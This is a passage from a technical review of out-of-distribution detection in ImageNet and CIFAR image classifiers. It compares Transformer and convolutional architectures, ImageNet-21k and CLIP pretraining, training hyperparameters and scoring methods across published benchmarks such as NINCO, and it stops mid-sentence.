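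Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. On OpenImage-O, MaxLogit, ViM and ASH-B raised the average AUROC above that of MSP by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the differences were 0.7, 0 and −0.3 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains on OpenImage-O largely to covariate shift. However, the results for a ResNet-50 on NINCO are similar to those on ImageNet-OOD, even though NINCO supposedly has the hidden shift. The mean AUROC was 81.5% for both MSP and MaxLogit, and 81.3% for ViM. Alternatively, these scores may help convolutional networks only with easy outliers. On the pretrained ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC on NINCO from 87.2% to 95.0%. Yang and colleagues tested no Transformers, so their results don't show how much of this gain would remain on ImageNet-OOD.

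### Outliers inside ImageNet itself

Rozumnyi and colleagues found outliers in the ImageNet-1k validation set itself, so these images come from the same source as the in-distribution ones. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. Two trained annotators reviewed each of these using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar known classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found that 655 images showed a specific class outside ImageNet-1k, such as a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 showed an ImageNet-1k class, and 980 remained ambiguous.

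EVA02-L does far worse on these 655 images than on the other clean sets. Its best FPR95 is 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. A ViT-B/16 reaches 69.0% at best. The margin of error with 655 images is about four points, which is too small to explain the gap between EVA02-L's results on these images and on the other sets.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. Somebody once mistook each of these images for a member of a known class, so they are an extreme selection of lookalikes. The training images went through the same collection process and presumably contain similar mistakes. If so, the classifier has learned to classify some barbs as electric rays. The 65% is best read as a result for the hardest cases, not as a correction to the NINCO figures.

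The discovery also affects every benchmark that uses the validation set as its ID data. About 1.3% of those images are outliers, and a detector is penalized for correctly rejecting them. This error is small next to the 41.6% in SSB-hard, but the outliers can take up part of the 5% of ID images that the usual threshold allows a detector to reject.

### Which sets researchers use now

More papers now use the clean sets, but mostly alongside the old ones. *NegRefine* (2025) uses the most carefully chosen sets among recent papers: iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, NINCO and the 2,715 cleaned images. Liang and colleagues list NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among their datasets, but also ImageNet-O, in which a fifth of the images contain known objects. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses all five OpenOOD v1.5 sets, including SSB-hard and Textures.

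OpenOOD v1.5 still gives the contaminated sets SSB-hard and Textures full weight in its headline averages. A flawless detector would presumably score OOD test images that contain known objects like any other ID images, so it would rank them correctly against ID images only half the time. If p is the share of such images in a set, its AUROC on that set would be 1 − p/2. That gives 79% on SSB-hard and, with a perfect result on NINCO, a near-OOD average of about 90%. The far-OOD average would be about 95%. ASH on a ResNet-50 already reaches 95.7%, so a higher far-OOD average is no longer good evidence of a better detector.

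By the same calculation, a flawless detector would have an average FPR95 of about 14% over the five sets. Müller and Hein (2025) and Guglielmo and Masana (2026) also include SSB-hard in their five-set averages. Contamination could easily have determined the order of the three best scores in the comparison of 44 models. Larger gaps, such as the one between GEN and energy, are less likely to be due to contamination, but results for NINCO alone would be better evidence.

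*ICONIC-444* warns that pretrained models may have seen images similar to the test outliers, which would inflate their scores even on a perfectly clean test set. Most of NINCO's 64 classes have a counterpart in ImageNet-21k, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear sign that pretraining helped more on those classes than on the others.

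## Does the advantage come from the architecture or the pretraining?

The detectors of 2021 combined a new architecture with a large labelled pretraining set, so either could explain their record results. The answer affects which model to choose, since convolutional networks can be pretrained the same way. Results on CIFAR suggest that the advantage comes from the Transformer architecture, while results on ImageNet-1k suggest that it comes from the pretraining. But ViTs with the same architecture and pretraining data can differ greatly in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, so neither explanation is complete.

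### The evidence from CIFAR

Koner and colleagues argued that the advantage comes from the architecture. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNets on CIFAR-10, enlarging the images as they did for OODformer, and used CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution dataset. ResNet-101 reached 98.0% accuracy but only 90.1% AUROC. DeiT-Tiny, with about a ninth as many parameters, had lower accuracy (95.4%) but higher AUROC (94.4%). ResNet-101's AUROC was only 2.3 points higher with pretraining than without, and some of that gain may come from enlarging the images, which Koner and colleagues found helpful on its own.

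The fairest comparison in their study is between DeiT-Small and ResNet-50, which are similar in size and were both trained on ImageNet-1k. DeiT-Small had an AUROC of 96.6% and ResNet-50 had 89.9%, and their accuracies differed by half a point. However, DeiT's training recipe includes much heavier augmentation than a standard ResNet's.

Miyai and colleagues trained only the last layer, used MSP, and found a much smaller gap between the same two architectures. Their ResNet-50, pretrained with a modern recipe, reached an AUROC of 88.3% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 73.9% for the reverse, about two points below DeiT-Small in each case. DeiT-Small was also about two points more accurate on both datasets. Its AUROC lead shrank from almost seven points to about two, but the ResNet's recipe, the fine-tuning and the score all changed, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

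Fort and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 with BiT (Big Transfer), a family of ResNets, and with MLP-Mixer, all pretrained on the same data, ImageNet-21k. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches like a ViT, but passes information between them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, including those for two other ViTs.

| Model | Labels in pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
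|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | yes | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| BiT R101x3 | yes | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | yes | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| ViT-B/16, stopped early | yes | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | no | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

The larger BiT network has over four times as many parameters as ViT-B/16 and slightly higher accuracy, yet its AUROC is five points lower with the Mahalanobis distance and eight points lower with MSP. This is good evidence that something other than the pretraining data contributes to the gap. Attention is probably not the cause, because MLP-Mixer does almost as well as ViT without it. Fort and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT, but they did not test any of the three without pretraining, so they cannot tell from their results how much each one gained.

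MLP-Mixer is worse than ViT at out-of-distribution detection on ImageNet-1k. In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 classifiers, it had an average FPR95 of 63.3% with the Mahalanobis distance, against 25.7% for the Augreg ViT-B/16. It is also a much weaker classifier than that ViT, with an accuracy of 76.6%. A tiny ViT with a similar accuracy (75.5%) had an FPR95 of 55.5%, so most of the gap probably reflects MLP-Mixer's generally weak features.

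The last two rows of the table show the effect of labels by comparing a supervised ViT with one pretrained using DINO, a method that needs no labels. The DINO model reached only 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the supervised ViT early, at about the same accuracy. The supervised model's AUROC was still four points higher with the Mahalanobis distance and almost eight points higher with MSP. The DINO model beat the earlier record but scored slightly below the larger BiT, so changing the pretraining was enough to remove the Transformer's lead.

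Fort and colleagues state that the DINO model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. That may be a mistake, since Miyai and colleagues note that most self-supervised models have no public version pretrained on a dataset larger than ImageNet-1k. If the model was pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, the difference would reflect less data as well as the lack of labels.

### ImageNet classifiers with and without ImageNet-21k

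Müller and Hein's comparison includes several architectures in two versions, one trained only on ImageNet-1k and one first pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Model | Type | Mahalanobis, 21k | Mahalanobis, 1k only | MSP, 21k | MSP, 1k only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (Augreg) | Transformer | 25.7 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 64.3 |
| ViT-S/16 (Augreg) | Transformer | 36.7 | 49.3 | 57.0 | 64.8 |
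| DeiT III-B/16 | Transformer | 39.8 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 59.7 |
| SwinV2-B | Transformer | 41.6 | 47.9 | 43.4 | 62.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 33.6 | 54.2 | 41.7 | 61.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | convolutional | 25.0 | 46.3 | 36.5 | 58.8 |

In every pair, the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k is better with both scores. This pretraining lowered FPR95 by 24 points for ViT-B/16 and 21 for ConvNeXtV2-B, and the two pretrained models are practically tied. Without it, ViT-B/16 has no advantage over a plain ResNet-50 (49.5%), which is less than a third the size.

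Some of the five test sets contain in-distribution objects, which distort these averages, but the tie also holds on NINCO, where the pretrained ViT-B/16 had an FPR95 of 31.3% and ConvNeXtV2-B had 30.3%. Without training on ImageNet-21k, ConvNeXtV2-B had an FPR95 of 58.9%.

Pretraining also makes these models better classifiers, but higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole effect. The small ConvNeXtV2-T with ImageNet-21k pretraining is a much better detector than the larger ConvNeXtV2-B without it, with an FPR95 of 32.5% compared with 46.3%, although their accuracies are nearly equal (85.1% and 85.5%).

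Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared two Transformers, ViT and Swin, with two convolutional networks, BiT and ConvNeXt, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They concluded that the two kinds of network "perform equally well" at detecting ImageNet-O images. Hendrycks and colleagues chose those images because they fooled a ResNet-50, which makes the test hard for convolutional networks. Pinto and colleagues also criticise earlier studies that pretrained only the Transformers on the larger dataset.

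One of their experiments bears on the idea that attention helps by using information from the whole object. They joined a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one image, so that either half was enough to predict the label, and fine-tuned each network on these images. Then they randomised one half at a time. ViT-B/16 was still 99.8% accurate when the photograph was random, but its accuracy fell to 48.6%, which is chance level, when the digit was random. It had learned to use the simple digit and ignore the photograph, as had ConvNeXt-B (99.9% and 48.3%). Global attention allows a network to combine all parts of an image, but training does not necessarily make it do so.

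Transformers still lead on CIFAR, however. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, Müller and Hein report an average FPR95 over six OOD datasets of 25.5% for ViT-S/16 and 52.5% for ConvNeXt-T, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k and scored with the Mahalanobis distance. Even a SwinV2-S pretrained only on ImageNet-1k did better than the ConvNeXt, with 40.1%. This comparison includes only one ConvNeXt, and the ViT's success may depend on how the networks adapt to small, enlarged images. Still, architecture may matter in some settings despite the tie on ImageNet-1k.

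The benefit of pretraining may not carry over to every kind of image either. On a task from *ICONIC-444*, the dataset of industrial images, ConvNeXt and ViT did not consistently beat ResNet. Pretraining a ConvNeXt on ImageNet generally helped it detect the benchmark's "extreme" outliers, which the *ICONIC-444* paper attributes to general knowledge of shapes and textures. This benefit is weaker than on ImageNet-1k, where pretraining also helps detect outliers that closely resemble known classes.

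### More pretraining data is not always better

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 fine-tuned or fully trained classifiers on NINCO, each with eleven scores. Using each model's best score, the twelve trained only on ImageNet-1k had a mean FPR95 between 53.7% and 64.1%, although their accuracies ranged from 77.7% to 85.1%. The nine pretrained on ImageNet-21k ranged from 27.5% to 53.2%, so even the worst of them narrowly beat the best of the twelve. BiT, an older ResNet, reached 40.7% with an accuracy of only 82.3%.

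Larger datasets did not have the same effect. When Google's JFT-300M images were added to the training of EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, its accuracy improved from 84.9% to 86.8%, but its best FPR95 worsened from 53.7% to 55.7%. Training with image-caption pairs, as in CLIP, gave similarly weak results. The models in the next table all use the ViT-B/16 architecture at a resolution of 384 pixels, and their final training stage is on ImageNet-1k.

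| Pretraining | Accuracy | Best mean FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.1 | 57.1 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's captions | 86.2 | 53.7 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B captions | 86.6 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet-21k, DeiT III recipe | 86.7 | 47.7 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B captions, then ImageNet-12k | 87.2 | 40.1 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's captions, then ImageNet-12k | 87.0 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-21k, Augreg recipe | 86.0 | 27.5 |

ImageNet-12k is ImageNet-21k without the classes that have few images. Adding it as a middle training stage lowered the FPR95 of the two CLIP models by 9 and 15 points, which suggests that training on many labelled classes improves the features in a way that captions alone did not. CLIP using only class names, without fine-tuning, did much worse still (67.1% for a Large model).

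Part of CLIP's weakness here comes from the score, so these results do not mean that its features are unsuitable. Müller and Hein later tested a ViT-B/16 with CLIP and ImageNet-12k pretraining and found an average FPR95 of 43.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. Rescaling the feature vectors to length 1 lowered this to 28.1%, about the same as the Augreg ViT-B/16 with the same rescaling (28.3%). A much larger ViT pretrained with SigLIP, which also learns from image-text pairs, reached 28.8% without rescaling.

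There is also a gap between the two ImageNet-21k rows, even though DeiT III and Augreg share an architecture and a pretraining dataset. Müller and Hein tested five ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and their average FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 25.7% to 54.2%. The worst of them did worse than the Augreg model pretrained without ImageNet-21k. The training recipe can evidently undo the benefit of both the architecture and the dataset, at least for this score.

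### Which comparisons hold data, size and recipe fixed

An ideal test of architecture would train a Transformer and a convolutional network of the same size on the same data in the same way. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, came close by using a unified training setup, and credited the Transformer's advantage largely to its self-attention-like architecture. But they measured how well networks classify unusual images, and a network can do this well without being able to reject images from new classes.

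Pinto and colleagues also object to this kind of setup. Matching DeiT to a ResNet-50 meant cutting its training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its augmentation and regularisation, which made DeiT perform much worse than usual. They therefore kept each model's standard recipe. This is better for someone who wants the best detector, but it doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the recipe.

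Model size is also hard to match. Pinto and colleagues point out that ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have almost the same number of parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation per image because it divides the image into more patches.

The table lists the most useful comparisons. The first four change the architecture and the last two change the pretraining.

| Comparison | Pretraining data | Size | Recipe | Result |
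|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small and ResNet-50 (Koner and colleagues) | same | similar | different | AUROC 96.6 and 89.9 |
| DeiT-Small and ResNet-50 (Miyai and colleagues) | same | similar | different, both modern | AUROC 90.7 and 88.3 |
| ViT-B/16 and BiT R101x3 (Fort and colleagues) | same | BiT much larger | different | AUROC 95.5 and 90.1 |
| ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXtV2-B (Müller and Hein) | same | similar | different | FPR95 25.7 and 25.0 |
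| ViT-B/16 with and without ImageNet-21k (Müller and Hein) | different | same | same family | FPR95 25.7 and 49.6 |
| Two ViT-S models (Kuang and Wong) | different | same | same, except for training time | AUPR-out 7.6 points apart |

None of the first four comparisons holds all three factors fixed, so they don't show how much the Transformer architecture contributes by itself. The effect of pretraining is better established. Kuang and Wong's two models differ only in training data and total training time, and the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k was the better detector at full precision.

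Kuang and Wong also found that this advantage shrank when they quantised the models, which means storing each model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. At 4 bits, the gap between the two fell from 7.6 points to 2.1. Compressing a model for a small device could therefore remove most of the benefit of the larger pretraining set.

### Had the models already seen the "unknown" classes?

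ImageNet-21k contains many of the classes that benchmarks treat as unknown. For example, a ViT may learn to recognise fur seals in pretraining, lose the fur seal output when fine-tuning replaces the last layer, and then be tested on fur seals as outliers. *Overlap* here means that an OOD class, or one very close to it, was also a class in the pretraining data, whether or not the test images themselves were included.

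A fur seal is still OOD for the final classifier, but the features may separate fur seals from sea lions only because the network was pretrained to classify both. If so, the benchmark would overstate how well the detector works on objects that were in neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning data. The same objection applies to the 2021 results, since many CIFAR-100 classes are also in ImageNet-21k.

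Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no clear sign on NINCO that class overlap with ImageNet-21k explains the benefit of pretraining. Of NINCO's 64 classes, 55 have a counterpart in ImageNet-21k and nine have none. If overlap explained the benefit, the benefit should be much smaller on those nine. For the ViT-B/16 at 384 pixels with the Mahalanobis distance, pretraining lowered the mean FPR95 from 60.6% to 26.8% on the overlapping classes and from 56.6% to 31.7% on the other nine, a smaller drop but still a large one.

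Their results cover seven pairs of models, with one model in each pair pretrained on ImageNet-21k and the other not. The table shows the reduction in mean FPR95 from this pretraining, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that pretraining made detection worse.

| Model | Mahalanobis, overlap | Mahalanobis, no overlap | MSP, overlap | MSP, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | 33.8 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 13.5 |
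| DeiT III-B, 384 pixels | 9.1 | 16.3 | 6.8 | −2.5 |
| DeiT III-B, 224 pixels | 8.1 | 14.6 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| SwinV2-B | −1.8 | 18.8 | 20.9 | 6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2 | 28.3 | 18.3 | 12.7 |
| BiT | 32.1 | 42.3 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | −1.1 | 3.5 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| **Mean** | **13.5** | **21.2** | **13.9** | **7.1** |

With the Mahalanobis distance, only the ViT gained more on the overlapping classes. The other six models gained more on the classes without overlap, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. With MSP, all seven gained more on the overlapping classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the two groups differ in size and difficulty. Nine classes are also very few, and since all seven pairs share them, one or two unusual classes could explain why the pairs agree. Overlap may well add to the benefit for some scores, but it cannot explain all of it,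 because the ViT's FPR95 fell by 25 points on classes that ImageNet-21k does not contain.

Miyai and colleagues tested whether outliers are easier to detect when they come from classes seen during pretraining. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10, and used images from 30 ImageNet classes as outliers. The result depended on the pretraining method. With MSP, the supervised DeiT-Small had an AUROC of 98.2% on the ImageNet outliers and 90.7% on CIFAR-100 outliers. A DINO model of the same size did worse on the ImageNet outliers (80.0%) than on CIFAR-100 (86.1%). When the last layer was trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the DINO model's AUROC on the ImageNet outliers was only 56.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

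Their explanation is that supervised pretraining pulls all images of a class together, so an outlier class seen in pretraining forms a compact cluster away from the known classes. Self-supervised pretraining spreads these images out, and some end up in regions that the new last layer assigns to a known class. This gives the overlap objection some support for ViTs pretrained with labels, which do best on NINCO. However, the ImageNet photographs are much sharper than enlarged CIFAR images, which may partly explain why the supervised model detected them easily.

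The most direct test is to remove the overlapping classes and pretrain again. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) did this with a ResNet-50, leaving out ImageNet classes such as desks and folding chairs that matched the unseen classes in its test. The results changed only marginally. *OpenPatch* (2023) removed all related classes from the pretraining data of a detector for 3D objects. Performance dropped slightly, which the paper attributes mostly to having fewer training examples. Both results suggest that overlap matters little, but the first study groups images into new classes and the second does not use photographs, so neither is conclusive for ViTs.

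One could test this for ViTs by pretraining the same model twice on ImageNet-21k, once without the classes that match the 55 NINCO classes and once without an equal number of unrelated images. The second run is necessary because removing any images also leaves the model with less data, which was a problem in both of these studies.

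## Which supervised training choices make a better detector?

Five ViT-B/16 models pretrained on the same dataset, ImageNet-21k, had average FPR95 values between 25.7% and 54.2% with the Mahalanobis distance, so other training choices must matter a great deal. To find them, Müller and Hein tested 296 ViTs with known training settings in 2024. For ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the weight decay in pretraining and the learning rate in fine-tuning largely determine whether a Mahalanobis detector rejects images as simple as noise or a plain colour. Neither setting affects accuracy much, so users can't see the difference from accuracy alone.

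### The 296 models

Most of the pool, 222 models, consists of Augreg checkpoints with the ViT-B/16 or ViT-B/32 architecture. Steiner and colleagues had trained each of them for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k for 20,000 steps. They varied four settings:

- the weight decay in pretraining, 0.03 or 0.1;
- the augmentation, in seven levels from none to strong;
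- dropout and stochastic depth, which randomly switch off parts of the network during training, at 0 or 0.1;
- the learning rate in fine-tuning, which sets how far each step moves the weights, 0.01 or 0.03.

Two architectures and two datasets bring the total to 224 combinations, and the pool contains all but two of them. Another group produced the other 74 models by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet-1k with many different settings.

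Müller and Hein concentrated on three scores (MaxLogit, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis) and tested each on both NINCO and the 17 unit tests.

### Weight decay and the fine-tuning learning rate

As in the original NINCO study, the strongest detectors on NINCO combined ImageNet-21k pretraining with the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein published separate results for the 54 ViT-B/16 models with this pretraining. The table averages these results by weight decay and learning rate. The columns after accuracy give FPR95.

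| Weight decay | Learning rate | Models | Accuracy | NINCO, Mahalanobis | Unit tests, Mahalanobis | NINCO, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 83.3 | 33.4 | 0.1 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 82.7 | 37.9 | 51.7 | 49.2 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 83.1 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 51.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 83.1 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 47.8 |

With the larger weight decay and the smaller learning rate, 13 of the 14 models passed all 17 unit tests, and the other failed one. With the larger learning rate, all 27 models failed at least six tests, and their average FPR95 ranged from 27.5% to 83.1%. With the smaller weight decay and the smaller learning rate, five models passed every test and eight failed between four and thirteen.

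These comparisons are unusually clean because each pretrained checkpoint appears twice, once with each learning rate. One checkpoint had 83.3% accuracy both times, but its FPR95 on the unit tests was 0% with the smaller learning rate and 27.5% with the larger one. The 27.5% result was the mildest of the 27 failures. Another checkpoint had 84.4% accuracy and a unit-test FPR95 of 0% with the smaller learning rate, compared with 83.9% and 52% with the larger one.

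The learning rate matters much less on photographs. The smaller rate gave better NINCO results for 25 of the 27 checkpoints, but usually by only a few points. A researcher who tested only on NINCO would probably conclude that both rates work and miss that half of these detectors accept large numbers of meaningless images.

Steiner and colleagues advise users to pick the checkpoint with the highest accuracy in pretraining. For a Mahalanobis detector, this is good advice only after the other two settings are right. Among models with the larger weight decay and the smaller learning rate, Müller and Hein found a rank correlation of −0.72 between pretraining accuracy and FPR95 on NINCO. (A rank correlation compares two orderings, with 1 for identical and −1 for reversed.) They therefore recommend the following recipe:

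1. Pretrain on ImageNet-21k with the larger weight decay.
2. Among the resulting checkpoints, choose the one with the highest pretraining accuracy.
3. Fine-tune it with the small learning rate.
4. Use the Mahalanobis distance as the score.

Users of downloaded models can check most of this, since the file names of Augreg checkpoints list the weight decay and both learning rates. For example, the small ViT that Kuang and Wong took from this collection has a weight decay of 0.1 but a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.03. The larger learning rate was probably harmless for them because they scored the model with MSP, but I would not expect it to be safe for a Mahalanobis detector.

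The study tests only two values for each of these settings, so it can't show whether a weight decay of 0.3 or a learning rate of 0.003 would be better still. The results are also specific to this training recipe. A weight decay of 0.1 can have a different effect with another optimiser or schedule, so it isn't directly comparable to DeiT's 0.05.

### Why might these settings matter?

Müller and Hein suggest that a larger weight decay gives the feature space a helpful structure during pretraining, and that a small learning rate preserves it during fine-tuning. They did not test this hypothesis, but they also applied the Mahalanobis distance to every checkpoint before fine-tuning, and those results provide a partial check.

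The results support the first half of the hypothesis. Before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, the checkpoints with the larger weight decay had an average FPR95 of 51.1% on NINCO, compared with 70.2% for the others. The larger weight decay gave a lower FPR95 in all 13 pairs of checkpoints with the same augmentation and dropout. Weight decay therefore changes the pre-trained features in a way that affects this score.

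The evidence fits less well with the idea that a small learning rate preserves an ability learned in pretraining. Every pretrained checkpoint failed at least 11 of the 17 unit tests, with an average FPR95 between 46% and almost 100%. After fine-tuning with the small learning rate, most of the same checkpoints passed. Fine-tuning must therefore have built the ability, and the larger learning rate either failed to build it or destroyed it again. Skipping fine-tuning is not a solution either, since it improved all 54 models on NINCO.

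### The best recipe depends on the score

Training settings that work well for MaxLogit can work badly for the Mahalanobis distance. The best MaxLogit result on NINCO, 43.3%, came from a model trained with the smaller weight decay, light augmentation, no dropout and the larger learning rate. This model passed all the unit tests with MaxLogit but failed 15 of them with the Mahalanobis distance.

MaxLogit is the safer choice when the training history is unknown. Across the 54 models, its average FPR95 on the unit tests never exceeded 2.3%. But the Mahalanobis distance was better on NINCO for all 54, usually by more than ten points. Energy with ReAct may be a reasonable compromise. It did well on the unit tests for all the models, and its FPR95 on NINCO was 34% to 37% for models trained with light augmentation and no dropout.

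For models trained only on ImageNet-1k, stronger augmentation helped with almost every score. With MaxLogit, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection on NINCO was 0.88, so the settings that made a better classifier nearly always made a better detector. The Mahalanobis distance could reach a lower FPR95 on NINCO, but with it many models failed the unit tests badly, some with an FPR95 above 65%. A larger weight decay and a smaller learning rate again helped, although few of these models did well on both NINCO and the unit tests.

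The CLIP models did best with MaxLogit and other logit-based scores. Distance-based scores often had an FPR95 above 90%, though the results for rescaled features in the previous section suggest that part of this failure comes from the score. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned CLIP models (a "model soup") did not consistently help.

### 525 classifiers and eleven levels of difficulty

In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared far more models but controlled their settings less closely. They tested 525 publicly available ImageNet-1k classifiers, including convolutional networks and many kinds of Transformer.

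They wanted to avoid the bias of ImageNet-O against ResNet-50. Every other model in their study did better on ImageNet-O than that ResNet-50 did. Their solution is to build a separate test for each model:

1. Take the classes of ImageNet-21k and remove those that match an ImageNet-1k class, lie above or below one in WordNet, or are part of the same object. "Pool table" has to go because ImageNet-1k contains "pool ball".
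2. For each remaining class, use 150 images to measure the model's average confidence. This is the *severity* of the class, since outliers that get high confidence are hard to detect.
3. Sort the classes by severity and form groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. Pick eleven groups, from the easiest (severity 0) through the median (severity 5) to the hardest (severity 10).
5. Compute the AUROC for each group, using 50 different images per class.

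Viceroy butterflies are among the hardest outliers. They look so much like monarch butterflies, an ImageNet-1k class, that every model classified more than half of them as monarchs. Few classes are this hard for every model. Most classes reached each severity level for at least one model, so a class that is easy for one classifier can be among the hardest for another.

Each model has its own test, so comparisons between models need care. If model A does better on its own hardest group than model B does on B's hardest group, A should also beat B on B's group, because no other group is harder for A than its own. This argument works only at the two ends of the scale. At severity 5, two models may be tested on quite different images, so a higher AUROC does not show which would do better on the same images.

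This benchmark is also contaminated, since more than a third of the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled from it contain a known object. Classifiers tend to be confident about such images, so the contaminated classes are probably concentrated in the highest severity levels. Nearly all models performed close to chance at severity 10, but some of their apparent errors may be correct recognitions of known objects.

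Models ranked similarly at most severity levels, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between levels 1 and 8, but the correlation was only 0.38 between levels 0 and 10. The model that best rejects obvious outliers is therefore not necessarily the best at rejecting lookalikes, although a ViT-L/32 with 384-pixel input ranked first at every level.

### A leading group of ViTs, without DeiT

Galil and colleagues found that a subset of ViTs beat all other models at detection, including those of similar size. This subset includes models trained with the original ViT recipe, the Augreg recipe, an improved version of ImageNet-21k pretraining, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for finding weights that can change slightly without raising the loss. Other recipes, including DeiT and DeiT III, did not produce outstanding detectors. Some of these less successful recipes used about as much data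 as the leading ones, so data alone cannot explain the difference, which Galil and colleagues attribute to an "unidentified ingredient".

This ranking mostly concerns MSP. Galil and colleagues also tried MaxLogit, entropy and two methods that need extra computation, but they left out the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein presume they did so because extracting features from the training images takes a lot of computation. The study shows that DeiT's outputs are unremarkable for OOD detection, but not whether its features are any better.

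Their MaxLogit results also show why a model and a score should be chosen together. Replacing MSP with MaxLogit made most of the 525 classifiers worse, but it helped the ViTs considerably. It improved the leading ViT-L/32 by 10.6%, which gave the best result of the study.

### Does distillation make DeiT a better detector?

Galil and colleagues measured the effect of each training method by comparing pairs of models with the same architecture and recipe, except that one used the method. Knowledge distillation consistently improved detection. It helped the most of the methods they compared at most severities above 3, while ImageNet-21k pretraining helped more at severities of 3 and below. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for deliberately altered images, made little difference.

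This suggests that the distilled versions of DeiT should detect outliers better than the plain ones, at least with MSP. But the published figures are averages over all pairs, so they don't show the gain for DeiT. DeiT's form of distillation may also affect a detector differently from the ordinary form. DeiT uses a separate token and only the teacher's top class, while ordinary distillation teaches the student the teacher's full set of probabilities. Touvron and colleagues report that ordinary distillation did not improve DeiT-B's accuracy.

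Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared DeiT-Ti and DeiT-B with and without distillation in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. MSP improved with distillation, but KNN got 8.96% worse on DeiT-B.

These numbers are error rates, not AUROC or FPR95 values. Zhu and colleagues argue that a detector should accept the images that the classifier gets right and reject all others, whether or not they belong to a known class. Their error rate is the share of test images that the detector wrongly accepts or rejects by this standard. The test images include ordinary ImageNet photographs, distorted and stylised versions of known classes, and four sets of outliers.

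This measure favors more accurate classifiers because they leave fewer wrong answers for the detector to catch. DeiT-B's accuracy gain from distillation could therefore explain some of the improvement with MSP. The KNN result is more striking because KNN got worse despite the same advantage.

One possible reason is that distillation shapes the outputs directly but the distances between features only indirectly. A distance-based detector's performance may also depend on which of the distilled model's two final vectors it uses. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation. For now, the distilled DeiT looks like the better choice with MSP, while it is worth trying both versions with a distance-based score.

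### Does higher accuracy bring better detection?

More accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors, as many researchers have assumed, but the relationship is weaker among the most accurate models. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Galil and colleagues. Across their 525 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65, higher than for any other property they examined. Among the most accurate 20% of models, which are the ones people would want to use, the correlation at each severity was only 0.34 to 0.43.

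The models in this study also differ in size, architecture and data, all of which could improve both accuracy and detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) removes these differences by comparing 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet-1k but with different methods. It tests 21 post-hoc detectors on each version, using eight OOD datasets, including NINCO and its unit tests. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so the main results are not about Transformers.

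Averaged over all detectors, AUROC first rose with accuracy and then fell slightly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 for models up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (76.2%), −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over the whole range. Most of the models in the lower range were adversarially trained, which reduces accuracy, so the rise may reflect that training method more than accuracy in general.

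Krumpl and colleagues report that the fall is statistically significant, but their calculation combines many results from the same few models, so the results are not independent. The correlation is also tiny (−0.08), and I would read it as no relationship rather than as evidence that accuracy harms detection.

For scores such as MSP, accuracy does bring a small benefit almost by definition. Let *a* be the classifier's accuracy. The AUROC is an average over ID images, so it splits into two parts:

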